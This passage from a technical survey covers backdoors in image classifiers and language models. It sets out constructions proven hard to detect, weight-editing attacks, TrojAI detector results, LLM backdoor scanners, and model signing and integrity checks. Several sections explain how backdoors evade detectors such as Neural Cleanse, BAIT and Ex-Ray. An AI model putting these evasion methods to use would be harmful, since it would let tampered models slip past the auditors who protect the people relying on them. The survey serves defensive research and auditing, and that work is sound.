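The proof relies on a problem called *Sparse PCA*. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In Sparse PCA the direction has only k non-zero entries out of d, and the question is whether it exists at all. The solver receives t vectors and has to decide whether they are pure noise or noise with extra variance θ along a hidden sparse direction:

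N(0, I) or N(0, I + θssᵀ).

N(0, I) stands for independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. Trying every set of non-zero entries would work, but with k = 22 and d = 512 there are about 10³⁸ sets. Researchers believe that every efficient method fails when θ is well below k√(log d / t). This belief rests on the presumed difficulty of another problem, *planted clique*, which involves detecting a small group of fully connected points hidden in a large random network.

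Subtracting the original weights w from the backdoored ones and dividing by the size of the noise gives exactly a Sparse PCA problem, with θ equal to the variance of ξ divided by the variance of the noise. An efficient auditor who could tell the backdoored model from one with only the noise added could therefore solve Sparse PCA. This holds even if the auditor knows the original weights. The guarantee is weaker than the signature construction's, because the proof shows that the auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider but gives no rate.

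Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, on house numbers (SVHN) and on traffic signs (GTSRB). Each row averages ten runs:

| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
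| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The paper's summary lists accuracy losses of 1.5 to 8 points, but the losses in the full results range from 0.2 to 9.1 points. The attack was unreliable on traffic signs, where its success rate varied by more than 20 points between runs.

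Three existing detectors did poorly. Choudhary and colleagues score each one by the gap between the shares of backdoored and noise-only models it flags. The average gap was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall. With ten models of each type per setting, chance alone would often produce gaps of 0.1 to 0.2, because the gap counts as positive whichever share is larger. UNICORN did better in some settings, such as traffic signs, where it flagged five of the ten backdoored Vision Transformers and none of the noise-only ones.

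### Does the proof cover the tested attack?

Critics have focused on the proof's comparison of the backdoored model with a noise-added one. Eggen and colleagues object that no natural training process produces a noise-added model, so the proof doesn't show that the backdoored file looks like an ordinary trained one. Choudhary and colleagues answer that the noise-added model is harmless. It gave the same answers as the original on 97% to nearly 100% of the test images, so a sound backdoor detector must not flag it. Any detector that catches the backdoor without flagging the harmless model would have to solve Sparse PCA.

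That answer holds for a detector that only has to recognise backdoors. But a buyer can be stricter and reject any file whose weights contain noise that training wouldn't leave. The theorem doesn't rule out such a check, and the buyer loses little by rejecting a harmless noisy model.

A more serious problem is that the backdoored models are less accurate than models with only the noise added. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so if no efficient test could tell the two kinds of model apart, they would be almost equally accurate. Adding only the noise lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while adding the backdoor as well lowered it by up to 9.1. For ResNet-18 on house numbers, the noise-only models averaged 94.3% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the backdoored ones averaged 85.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2. An auditor who knew the original model and flagged anything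 below 93% would be right most of the time.

The likely explanation is that the secret signal was far stronger than the theorem allows. For ResNet-18, with k = 22, d = 512 and ten classes, the threshold k√(log d / t) is about 17. The experiments used values of θ between 419 and 1,164 times k, or roughly 9,000 to 26,000. At those values, the secret part of each change was typically four to seven times as long as the noise meant to hide it. If an auditor subtracted the original weights, ordinary PCA would immediately show that the changes for all the classes lay almost along a single line.

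Choudhary and colleagues report these ratios and argue that they don't grow as the layers get wider. That is compatible with a theorem about ever wider layers, but it gives no guarantee for a layer of fixed width. The figures for the Vision Transformers are similar, so the theorem doesn't cover them either, despite their small losses of accuracy. An auditor without the original weights has a harder task, because the trained weights obscure the change. For that auditor, the evidence that the backdoor is hidden comes from the three detectors, not the proof.

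An attacker may be able to weaken the signal enough to satisfy the theorem and still have a working trigger, but the published experiments don't show this.

### Directions that the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference model, but they also give up the proof. They start from the premise that any trained classifier must already have directions in its latent space that separate one class from another. A backdoor that strengthens one of these directions might look like something the network learned by itself.

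The attacker adds an extra layer just before the output and trains the network normally. The attacker then fits a linear classifier to the feature vectors of two classes to find the direction from one class to the other, makes this direction sparse by keeping only its largest entries, and multiplies the extra layer's weights by a matrix that increases their variance along it. Finally, the attacker merges the extra layer into the output layer by multiplying their weights together, so the finished network has its usual architecture. The trigger is an image pattern optimised to push feature vectors along the strengthened direction.

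The researchers tested 16 pairs of classes on ResNet18 and Vision Transformer networks, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. Attack success rates were between 85% and 100%, and Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in every case. But they also tried the same triggers on the clean networks, with very mixed results:

| Network and classes | Trigger works on clean model | Trigger works on backdoored model | Accuracy before and after |
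|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 0% | 89% | 99%, 99% |
| ResNet18, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 98%, 98% |
| ResNet18, background to debris (tissue) | 53% | 85% | 93%, 84% |
| Vision Transformer, car to truck (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 95% | 95%, 94% |

The edit clearly matters for the blood cells, but for cars and trucks the trigger is mostly an ordinary adversarial example, and the edit adds only four points.

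Eggen and colleagues acknowledge two reasons why the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues doesn't apply here. Trained weights don't follow a known random distribution, and the secret direction is no longer random, so an auditor with suitable images could estimate it. They still conjecture that detection is impractical, even for an auditor who knows both the direction and strength of the change. Trained networks already have many directions with unusually high variance, and nobody has a general way to tell a planted one from a learned one.

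The conjecture is hard to test because it applies only to some settings, and the paper gives no range for how strong the planted change can be before it becomes detectable. It also assumes that the auditor can't train clean networks for comparison. That may be true of a small company that outsources its training, but not of a large developer checking a supplier's model.

### Obfuscation, and what an attacker must control

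A more general approach scrambles the whole network. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* is a cryptographic technique for rewriting programs. If two programs have the same length and behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten version came from. Kalavasis and colleagues use this technique to hide backdoors in a broad class of neural networks and in language models. They convert the network to a circuit of logical operations, insert the backdoor, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a neural network.

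Obfuscation of this kind is still far too slow for practical use. The clean networks in the comparison also have to contain obfuscated circuits, as Bogdanov and colleagues point out. An auditor who expected an ordinary network would therefore see at once that the edited one was unusual.

Hiding only a backdoor's trigger is easier than hiding the backdoor itself. Eggen and colleagues describe earlier work by Draguns and others, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformer language models. Someone who reads the weights may notice the additions but can't efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor.

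The quantum attack discussed in CIRG's *Initial Assessment* applies to lattices with special structure. It does not directly affect the assumptions behind any of these proofs, because the lattice-based assumptions concern lattices without special structure and Sparse PCA doesn't involve lattices.

Most attackers are limited more by access than by mathematics. The two constructions with the strongest proofs that they stay hidden work only for someone who generates the random numbers before training, such as a contractor or an employee who runs the training. Someone who gets hold of a finished file and swaps in a tampered random layer would also have to retrain and replace the later layers, because those learned to work with the original one. Sparse Backdoor needs only the finished file and some sample images, but at the settings tested so far, an auditor who has the original weights could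 find it with ordinary PCA.

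## How well can tampering be found without a trusted copy of the model?

A buyer who has only the finished model can read its weights and run it on chosen inputs, but has no earlier version to compare it with. In tests under these conditions, the best detectors find most backdoors of a familiar kind. They do less well on unfamiliar models, and the main methods have very little to detect when an edit responds to only one exact input. Proofs rule out detection only in special cases, so for most models only experiments can show whether tampering can be found.

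The largest set of experiments comes from IARPA's TrojAI programme, which calls backdoors "trojans".

### How TrojAI tested detectors

Research teams wrote software that takes a model and returns the probability that it contains a backdoor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds, each devoted to one kind of task. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor:

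| Domain | Rounds | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as recognising malware | 6 | 2,568 |
| Agents trained by reward (reinforcement learning) | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

Most rounds had three sets of models. The teams received a training set and were told which of its models had backdoors. A test set stayed on NIST's machines, where the teams' software ran without a network connection, so they couldn't inspect those models by hand. Teams could submit a new version of their software roughly every 12 hours and adjust it based on the last score, so NIST also kept a holdout set to check that detectors hadn't just adapted to the test set. Later rounds provided fewer training models, in some cases one clean and one backdoored.

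TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which depends heavily on confidence. If a model had a backdoor, a detector that put the probability of one at 0.1 received a penalty of 2.3, and one that put it at 0.001 received 6.9, although both had wrongly classified the model as clean. Teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities to avoid large penalties. TrojAI eventually switched to the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

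The rounds mainly tested backdoors planted by training. NIST and its partners altered the images, texts or malware samples that the models learned from, or the rewards given to agents, and they used fine-tuning for all the language-model rounds. The report's section on direct weight editing covers ROME and a related method, BadEdit, which needed only 15 clean examples and their altered versions to plant a backdoor in GPT-J. It names no round that used either method. The scores below therefore measure how well detectors find trained backdoors, and are only indirect evidence about direct weight edits.

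False alarms were a major problem throughout. A clean model can look backdoored if it is bad at recognising one class or is easily fooled by adversarial examples. The test team reduced this confusion by building models that were accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples. Models in public repositories have not been selected for these qualities, so false alarms may be more common there.

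### Looking for signs in the weights

Weight analysis looks for tampering in the parameters alone, without running the model on test inputs. The usual method has three steps.

The software first reduces each layer to a list of measurements, such as its smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of its weights, and the singular values of its weight matrix. It then makes measurements from different models comparable. Finally, it trains a simple classifier on models known to be clean or backdoored and uses it to score new ones.

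The middle step is necessary because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose one neuron has incoming weights (3, 1) and another has (0, 2). Swapping the two, along with their outgoing connections, gives the same network, but the first weight in the file is now 0 instead of 3. A classifier that compares weights by position would treat the two versions as different. One solution is to sort the weights of each layer by size, which gives (0, 1, 2, 3) in both cases. Another is to use only measurements that don't depend on the order, such as singular values.

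One TrojAI team tested the effect of sorting. It treated each weight as a separate clue, kept the 1,000 weights that best separated clean from backdoored models, and fitted a linear classifier to them:

| Models | Training started from | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
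| Vision Transformer, traffic signs | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, street scenes | A pre-trained model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision Transformer, street scenes | A pre-trained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting the neurons made detection possible for networks trained from scratch. It made detection worse when the networks started from the same pre-trained model, because their neurons were already in the same order and sorting destroyed that alignment.

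Weight analysis is fast once the classifier has been trained, but it works less well on larger networks. A large network has many parameters that its task barely needs, so a backdoor can consist of tiny changes to many of them. Larger networks also yield more measurements, and a classifier with thousands of measurements but only a few dozen example models will find accidental patterns. For a fixed dataset and trigger type, TrojAI researchers found that detection became less accurate as models got bigger, though they warn that architectures also differ in other ways.

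A concentrated edit can also be hard to detect in a large layer. If an attacker replaces one row of a 4,096-row matrix with weights ten times the usual size, the variance of the whole matrix rises by only 2.4%, which might well be within the normal range for models of that type. An examiner who measured each row separately would spot the edited one immediately. Catching a single-neuron edit through weight analysis therefore depends on someone having thought to include the right measurement, and a classifier trained only on examples of trained backdoors is unlikely to rely on that measurement much.

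Some methods need no example models because they compare the classes within one network, relying on a side effect of training. The target class has last-layer weights w, and a triggered training image has a feature vector f. If the model gives the target class a probability p, one training step on that image changes w by a positive multiple of (1 − p)f. ReLU features are never negative, so triggered images can only push these weights up. One TrojAI team added up the last-layer weights for each class and applied a standard test for a single outlier.

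The side effect isn't always visible in the sum. Yu and colleagues show a ResNet18 in which the target class's weights looked normal but its bias was the highest of all the classes, so their millisecond scanner combines many measures. None of the other data-free detectors they compared it with found more than about 64% of backdoored models. Their benchmark of over 5,000 backdoored models includes some made by bit flips and direct changes to parameters, but the detection rate given earlier doesn't cover these. A scanner that checks only the last layer can't detect manual edits to an earlier layer if the last layer is unchanged.

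A score from weight analysis is also hard to act on, because it gives the buyer a probability that something is wrong but no trigger to test or show to the supplier.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion can supply such evidence. The method that started this line of work, Neural Cleanse, searches each class for the smallest pattern that forces other images into it. With the notation used earlier for a stamped image, it looks for the mask m and pattern t that minimise

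average loss of (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t for class c, plus λ times the sum of m.

The loss is small when the model assigns the stamped images to class c, and the second term penalises large patterns. Every class has some pattern that works, since covering the whole image with a photograph of a cat usually makes the model answer "cat". A backdoor creates a shortcut to its target class, so that class needs a much smaller pattern than the others.

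Suppose the smallest patterns for ten classes cover 15, 72, 80, 85, 88, 90, 94, 97, 101 and 108 pixels. The median is 89, and the median distance from it is 8.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.48 to estimate normal variation, which gives 12.6. The first class is 74 pixels below the median, or 5.9 times the normal variation. The method flags anything above 2, so it flags this class but not the next smallest, which scores 1.3. If the attacker had used a pattern of 75 pixels, the method would have flagged no class. This is why the large patterns of Hong and colleagues usually escaped detection.

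The search is slow because it runs a separate optimisation for every class. Yu and colleagues put the time at over eight days for a model with 250 classes. Some backdoors affect images of only one source class, and checking every pair of source and target classes in such a model would take 62,250 searches. K-Arm, a method from a TrojAI team, works on one candidate at a time and keeps returning to those whose patterns are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. For object detectors, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, although the limit was ten minutes. The same team reduced this to a few hundred seconds.

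Other improvements widen the range of triggers that can be found. TopoTrigger favours patterns in one compact piece and produces several different candidates. FeatureRE and UNICORN search for patches of pixels and also for changes to an image's features or style. Finding some TrojAI triggers, such as a colour filter over the whole picture, required this wider search. Other TrojAI triggers worked only in one colour or one part of the image.

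Text requires another approach, because a word can't change gradually. PICCOLO, which led two of the text rounds, replaces an unknown word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary, which it can adjust smoothly until the model mislabels the text. This usually produces a set of likely words rather than the exact trigger, so PICCOLO then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. Its AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 models.

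### Which edits escape

Trigger inversion cannot find an edit that responds to one exact input. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that moves many different images into a class, and the single-neuron attack of Tyukin and colleagues creates no such pattern. The added neuron is also off for almost every input, so nothing guides the search towards the trigger image, and it returns the same patterns it would have found in the untouched model.

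A sharp threshold can hide a pattern backdoor for the same reason. TrojAI researchers found that gradual search can usually home in on trained backdoors because the model also responds, more weakly, to patterns near the trigger. They built an attack called GRASP that makes the response drop more steeply around the trigger, and it evaded detectors that rely on gradual search. The data-free switch of Cao and colleagues has this steep drop by design.

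Researchers at Indiana University worked out, in more general terms, what makes a backdoor detectable. They compared the task a backdoored model has learned with the task it was supposed to learn, and proved an upper limit on the distance between the two. The limit is proportional to the share of ordinary inputs that the trigger would flip. That share is large for a pattern that works on every image, but practically zero for a single trigger image. For a single image, the limit is therefore also practically zero unless triggered inputs were heavily over-represented in training, which an edit doesn't require.

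The face recognition edits of Zehavi and colleagues escape for a different reason: there is no fixed list of classes to search.

Some detectors look for the effects of a trigger in a dataset. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces which inputs drive each decision of a network that monitors computer traffic, and groups the decisions that depend on the same inputs. In the paper's experiments, detection worked when only 1% of the data contained the trigger. The method assumes that the backdoor came from poisoned data, but someone who edits weights need not leave any triggered examples in the dataset.

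### Scores by domain

The table gives the best AUC in each group of rounds, where Reese and colleagues list one:

| Rounds | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2020–21 | – | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Text tasks, 2021–22 | 0.77 (one round) | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
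| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Reward-trained agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reward-trained agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The second column includes more than trigger reconstruction. For the reward-trained agents, the winning detector instead measured how strongly each observation affected the agent's choices. A backdoored agent might, for instance, show no sign of avoiding lava.

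Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the more successful approach overall, especially as the models grew. Weight analysis had an advantage when every model started from the same few pre-trained networks, as in the image round of September 2022, because unusual changes were easier to see.

The perfect scores for language models are weaker evidence than they look, because the test set held only 12 models. If about half were clean and the detector flagged none of those, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. The triggers were also easy to recognise. One was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a backdoored model given the word "mercury" would generate the other two words unprompted. For a later round, the organisers switched to backdoors that change what an answer is about, for example by making a correct reply drift into an advertisement for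 an invented product.

### Do detectors work on models they weren't built for?

NIST ran the detectors submitted to each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. Many did well only on their own round. One team's detector did well on the third round but poorly on the second and fourth, and another's did well on the fourth but poorly on the earlier two. The exception was the Purdue and Rutgers team, whose later detectors also did well on the second round and reasonably on the third. All of these tests were on image classifiers. Software that examines image classifiers usually can't even run on a language model, and Reese and colleagues report that moving a technique to a new domain took substantial work.

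Within a round, the teams' detectors showed ordinary overfitting. Early versions of one did very well on the training models but badly on the test models, and later versions narrowed the gap. Scores on the test and holdout sets were similar, so repeated submissions don't seem to have inflated the test results.

The two object detection rounds show how much a good score can depend on the choice of models. In the first, which used two architectures and one set of images, the linear weight classifier reached an AUC of 0.96. In the second, which used three architectures and more varied images, none of seven versions of the classifier scored above 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

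Some methods did transfer to new models. The detector for reward-trained agents had an AUC of 0.98 in new environments without adjustment. In a small experiment on pictures of clothing, sorted weights gave an AUC of up to 0.99 even when the training and test models had different triggers. In both cases, the new models still closely resembled the old ones.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Trigger inversion often finds a working pattern in a clean model. Networks pick up shortcuts from their training data, such as treating grass as evidence of a cow, and adding a patch of grass may then be enough to make the network label another animal as a cow. TrojAI calls these weaknesses *natural trojans*. In object detectors, success rate alone could not separate them from planted triggers. Natural trojans could succeed more than half the time, while the search sometimes recovered planted triggers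 so imperfectly that they worked only 50% to 70% of the time.

One TrojAI team tried to separate natural patterns from planted triggers with a method called Ex-Ray. Suppose a model recognises two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of internal features that, when swapped, turns a picture of either man into the other. Here those features describe the nose. If a scanner then finds a pattern that turns Alex into Brian, Ex-Ray checks which features the pattern changes. It treats the pattern as natural if it works through the nose, which is a real difference between the classes, and as a planted trigger if it works through unrelated features. This check improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17% to 41% and of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

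An attacker could exploit this rule. Eggen and colleagues plant their backdoor by strengthening a direction that already separates two classes, which is the kind of difference Ex-Ray is designed to treat as harmless. Nobody seems to have tested Ex-Ray against this backdoor.

The significance of a positive result therefore depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding whether to put a model into service may not care where a weakness came from, because an attacker can exploit a naturally occurring weakness too. Accusing a supplier, however, requires evidence of intent, which a working pattern doesn't provide.

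### Scanners for language models

Ordinary trigger inversion is poorly suited to language models. An examiner can try each class of an image classifier as the target, but a language model can reply with any text, so both the trigger and the target are unknown. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes how a gradual search for them oscillates without converging. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that some words legitimately lead to a response. For example, "magnificent" makes a review more likely to be classified as positive, and a scanner must exclude such words to avoid reporting them as triggers.

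BAIT, which won TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024, searches for the reply a backdoor produces instead of the trigger that activates it. Suppose a backdoor makes a model answer "Click this link for more information". BAIT appends "Click" to many harmless prompts and lets the model continue. A clean model's continuation varies with the prompt. The backdoored model has learned the whole sentence, so it keeps producing "this link for more information" with high probability. BAIT repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if any continuation scores above 0.9. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, and the team also used it on three OpenAI models they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service.

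*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT's average AUC was 0.98 across 153 models and six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for rival methods. BAIT relies on the attacker having chosen a fixed reply. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested it on models whose trigger was an input length of 90 or more, by the paper's measure. BAIT found either nothing or an unrelated sentence, and it didn't flag the clean models either.

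Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for models whose weights are available. It relies on three habits of backdoored models:

- They tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and will repeat pieces of them when prompted with the special markers of their chat format.
- When the trigger is present, they concentrate on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and their replies become much less varied.
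- They often respond to incomplete or misspelt versions of the trigger, so a scanner needn't find the exact text.

The scanner collects text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the reply varies, it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of the six models tested. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

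Memorised examples may not always appear in a model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one was related to the backdoor. This trigger was a topic and a tone, which is harder to detect than a fixed phrase.

In the broadest test so far, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026, *ToxScreen*) assume that the examiner knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no clean version of the model and no training data. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Three gradual search methods never recovered the trigger. The strings of text these methods found made the models misbehave, but they were general-purpose jailbreaks, which also work on models without backdoors.

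Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They tried about 24,000 tokens one by one, on roughly 150 prompts each, and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, whereas a real examiner would have to include it by luck or by trying everything. Testing the single tokens takes about 3.6 million runs of the model, which is manageable, but testing all ordered pairs from the same list would take about 86 billion. Some of the backdoors had no trigger phrase, and made the model hostile whenever a prompt concerned a particular person or company.

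Some of the poisoned models in their work had also become unusually easy to jailbreak in general. This is a cruder warning sign, but it may justify a closer look even if nobody finds the trigger.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) applies weight analysis to language models. The method computes a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger, a result compatible with a true success rate as low as about 81%. Attackers who knew the method could also defeat it. When Khilar trained eight models with a penalty designed to hide the trigger, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, though it still ranked first at some individual place in the network.

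BAIT and the Microsoft scanner would probably both miss a stealth edit, because they look for traces that training leaves, and a stealth edit would leave few of them. It uses no poisoned examples that the model could memorise, it doesn't teach the model a sentence as a unit, and misspelt versions of its trigger prompt rarely work.

### What a positive result is worth

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector finds 90% of them but also flags 2% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models:

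| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged models, or about 4%, have been tampered with. A negative result lowers the chance of tampering from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800, but only for the kinds of backdoor the detector can find.

Nobody knows the true rate of tampering in public repositories. About half the models in TrojAI were tampered with, and at that rate about 98% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a detector works well at low false-alarm rates, because AUC averages over all thresholds. If the suspicion scores of clean and tampered models follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 finds about 61% of tampered models when it falsely flags 2% of clean ones, but only about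 22% when it falsely flags 0.1%.

In the example above, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flagged models to be ones that had been tampered with. Showing that a detector's rate is this low would take a test on about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms. Yu and colleagues' main test had 210 clean models, and the Microsoft scanner's had 13. The scanner raised no false alarms on those 13, but its true rate could still be as high as 21%. If 1 model in 1,000 has been tampered with, anywhere from about 0.4% to 100% of the scanner's alarms could be real.

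Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with fast weight analysis, then checking the flagged ones with trigger inversion. If the second method also found 90% of tampered models and wrongly flagged 2% of clean ones, and its mistakes were independent of the first method's, 81 tampered models and about 40 clean ones would remain flagged, so two in three remaining alarms would be real. In practice, the mistakes are likely to overlap somewhat, because both methods may flag a clean model with a strong natural weakness.

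## What does comparison with a trusted copy reveal?

If a model file should be identical to the one its publisher released, comparing the two exposes every edit, however small. If the file is supposed to differ, as a fine-tuned model is, the owner has to distinguish intended changes from unintended ones.

### Fingerprints and signatures

The owner can check for changes by keeping a short fingerprint of the trusted model instead of a second copy. SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

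The original file's hash has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control, because anyone who posts a tampered file can post a matching hash beside it. Publishers can solve this by digitally signing the hash, so that users can check the signature with the publisher's public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full version of its software in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. A model usually consists of many files, so the software hashes each one and lists the hashes in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The signature covers those hashes.

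Publishers can sign models with their own long-lived keys or with Sigstore, a service that removes the need to keep a key safe. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes how Sigstore works. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate for one-time use and records the signature in a public log that nobody can rewrite. The user then checks that the signature came from the expected account. This check is essential because the company behind PoisonGPT could have validly signed its edited model under its own name, and only a user who expected EleutherAI's name would have noticed.

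NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Kaggle, Google's data science platform, has also integrated the standard. But a signature protects only users who check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), which studies how servers fetch models, found that checking at download was still a manual step. Red Hat distributes a tool that can check signatures automatically before a model starts.

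Publishers may also sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes the templates and settings files around a model, which the signature often doesn't cover. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but according to the paper, open repositories rarely do this.

Compression creates another gap, because many users run a version with rounded weights instead of the file that the publisher signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". If the rounding software always gives the same result for the same input, a user can round the signed original and compare fingerprints. That would expose an edit made during compression, but not the backdoors of Evans and Tanner, because those are already in the original and compression only activates them.

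### Checking a model while it runs

A check at download can't detect a later change to the copy in memory, such as the bit flips described earlier. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that the main processor usually hashes the file before sending the weights to a graphics processor, and an attacker may be able to change them on the way. The check also takes several minutes for a 100 GB model.

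Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing the weights on the graphics processor, which they say cuts the time from minutes to seconds. They arrange the hashes in a tree, where each block of weights has its own hash and each higher hash summarises those below it. After an update to one layer, the software recalculates only that layer's branch. But protecting the check from tampering depends on hardware features that were not yet available.

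Frequent checks of a whole model would still take time and memory bandwidth. The paper gives a memory speed of 1 TB per second for graphics processors. At that speed, just reading 100 GB takes a tenth of a second, during which the check competes with the model for access to memory.

Several methods therefore use calculations that need less computing power. The simplest is a checksum, which adds up a group of weights and compares the total with a stored one. A checksum can miss two bit flips that cancel out. If two weights are 5 and 8, flipping one bit in each can turn them into 1 and 12, which still add up to 13. *RADAR* (2021) uses a secret key to decide which weights to subtract instead of add. If the key subtracts the second weight, the total changes from −3 to −11, which reveals the flips. RADAR also groups weights that are far apart in memory, which makes it harder for an attacker to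 change two in the same group. *HASHTAG* (2021) replaces the checksum with a hash and reports detecting 100% of bit-flip attacks with no loss of accuracy.

For language models, *LM-Fix* (2025) reports detecting up to 99% of single bit flips and nearly all cases with more than two flips. The method slows the model by about 1% to 7.7% and can restore up to 50 damaged parameters per layer without reloading the model. The single flips it misses could matter, since an attack like OneFlip needs only one. If the missed flips are always in the same places, an attacker who knows the method can target them.

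Servers often keep intermediate results in memory, along with the weights, and reuse them for later requests that begin with the same text. These results are also worth protecting, and *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing the stored blocks and checking them each time the server reuses them.

### Reviewing an update against a brief

A valid signature shows who released a model and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that it was free of tampering at that point. It also doesn't help much when a team trusts its own base model and pays a supplier to fine-tune it. Even if the supplier signs the result, nearly every weight will differ from the base, and the team still has to decide whether to accept the changes.

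In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested whether a language model could judge if an update does anything that affects security beyond its intended change. The reviewing model receives a few sentences describing the intended change.

Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google, 1,520 times to write code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a secret project name in the prompt makes the generated code contact the wrong server, with a host name ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

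The raw difference between two versions contains about 100 million numbers, so a script condenses it into one page with two tables. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal vector with that token's own vector, and the score is high if the two point in similar directions. The script scores changes in the weights in the same way. For the second table, it takes the vector x of a token that appears in the example answers and feeds it into the last feed-forward layer of both models. Leaving out some scaling, the score of each token t in the vocabulary is

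⟨eₜ, f₁(x) − f₀(x)⟩,

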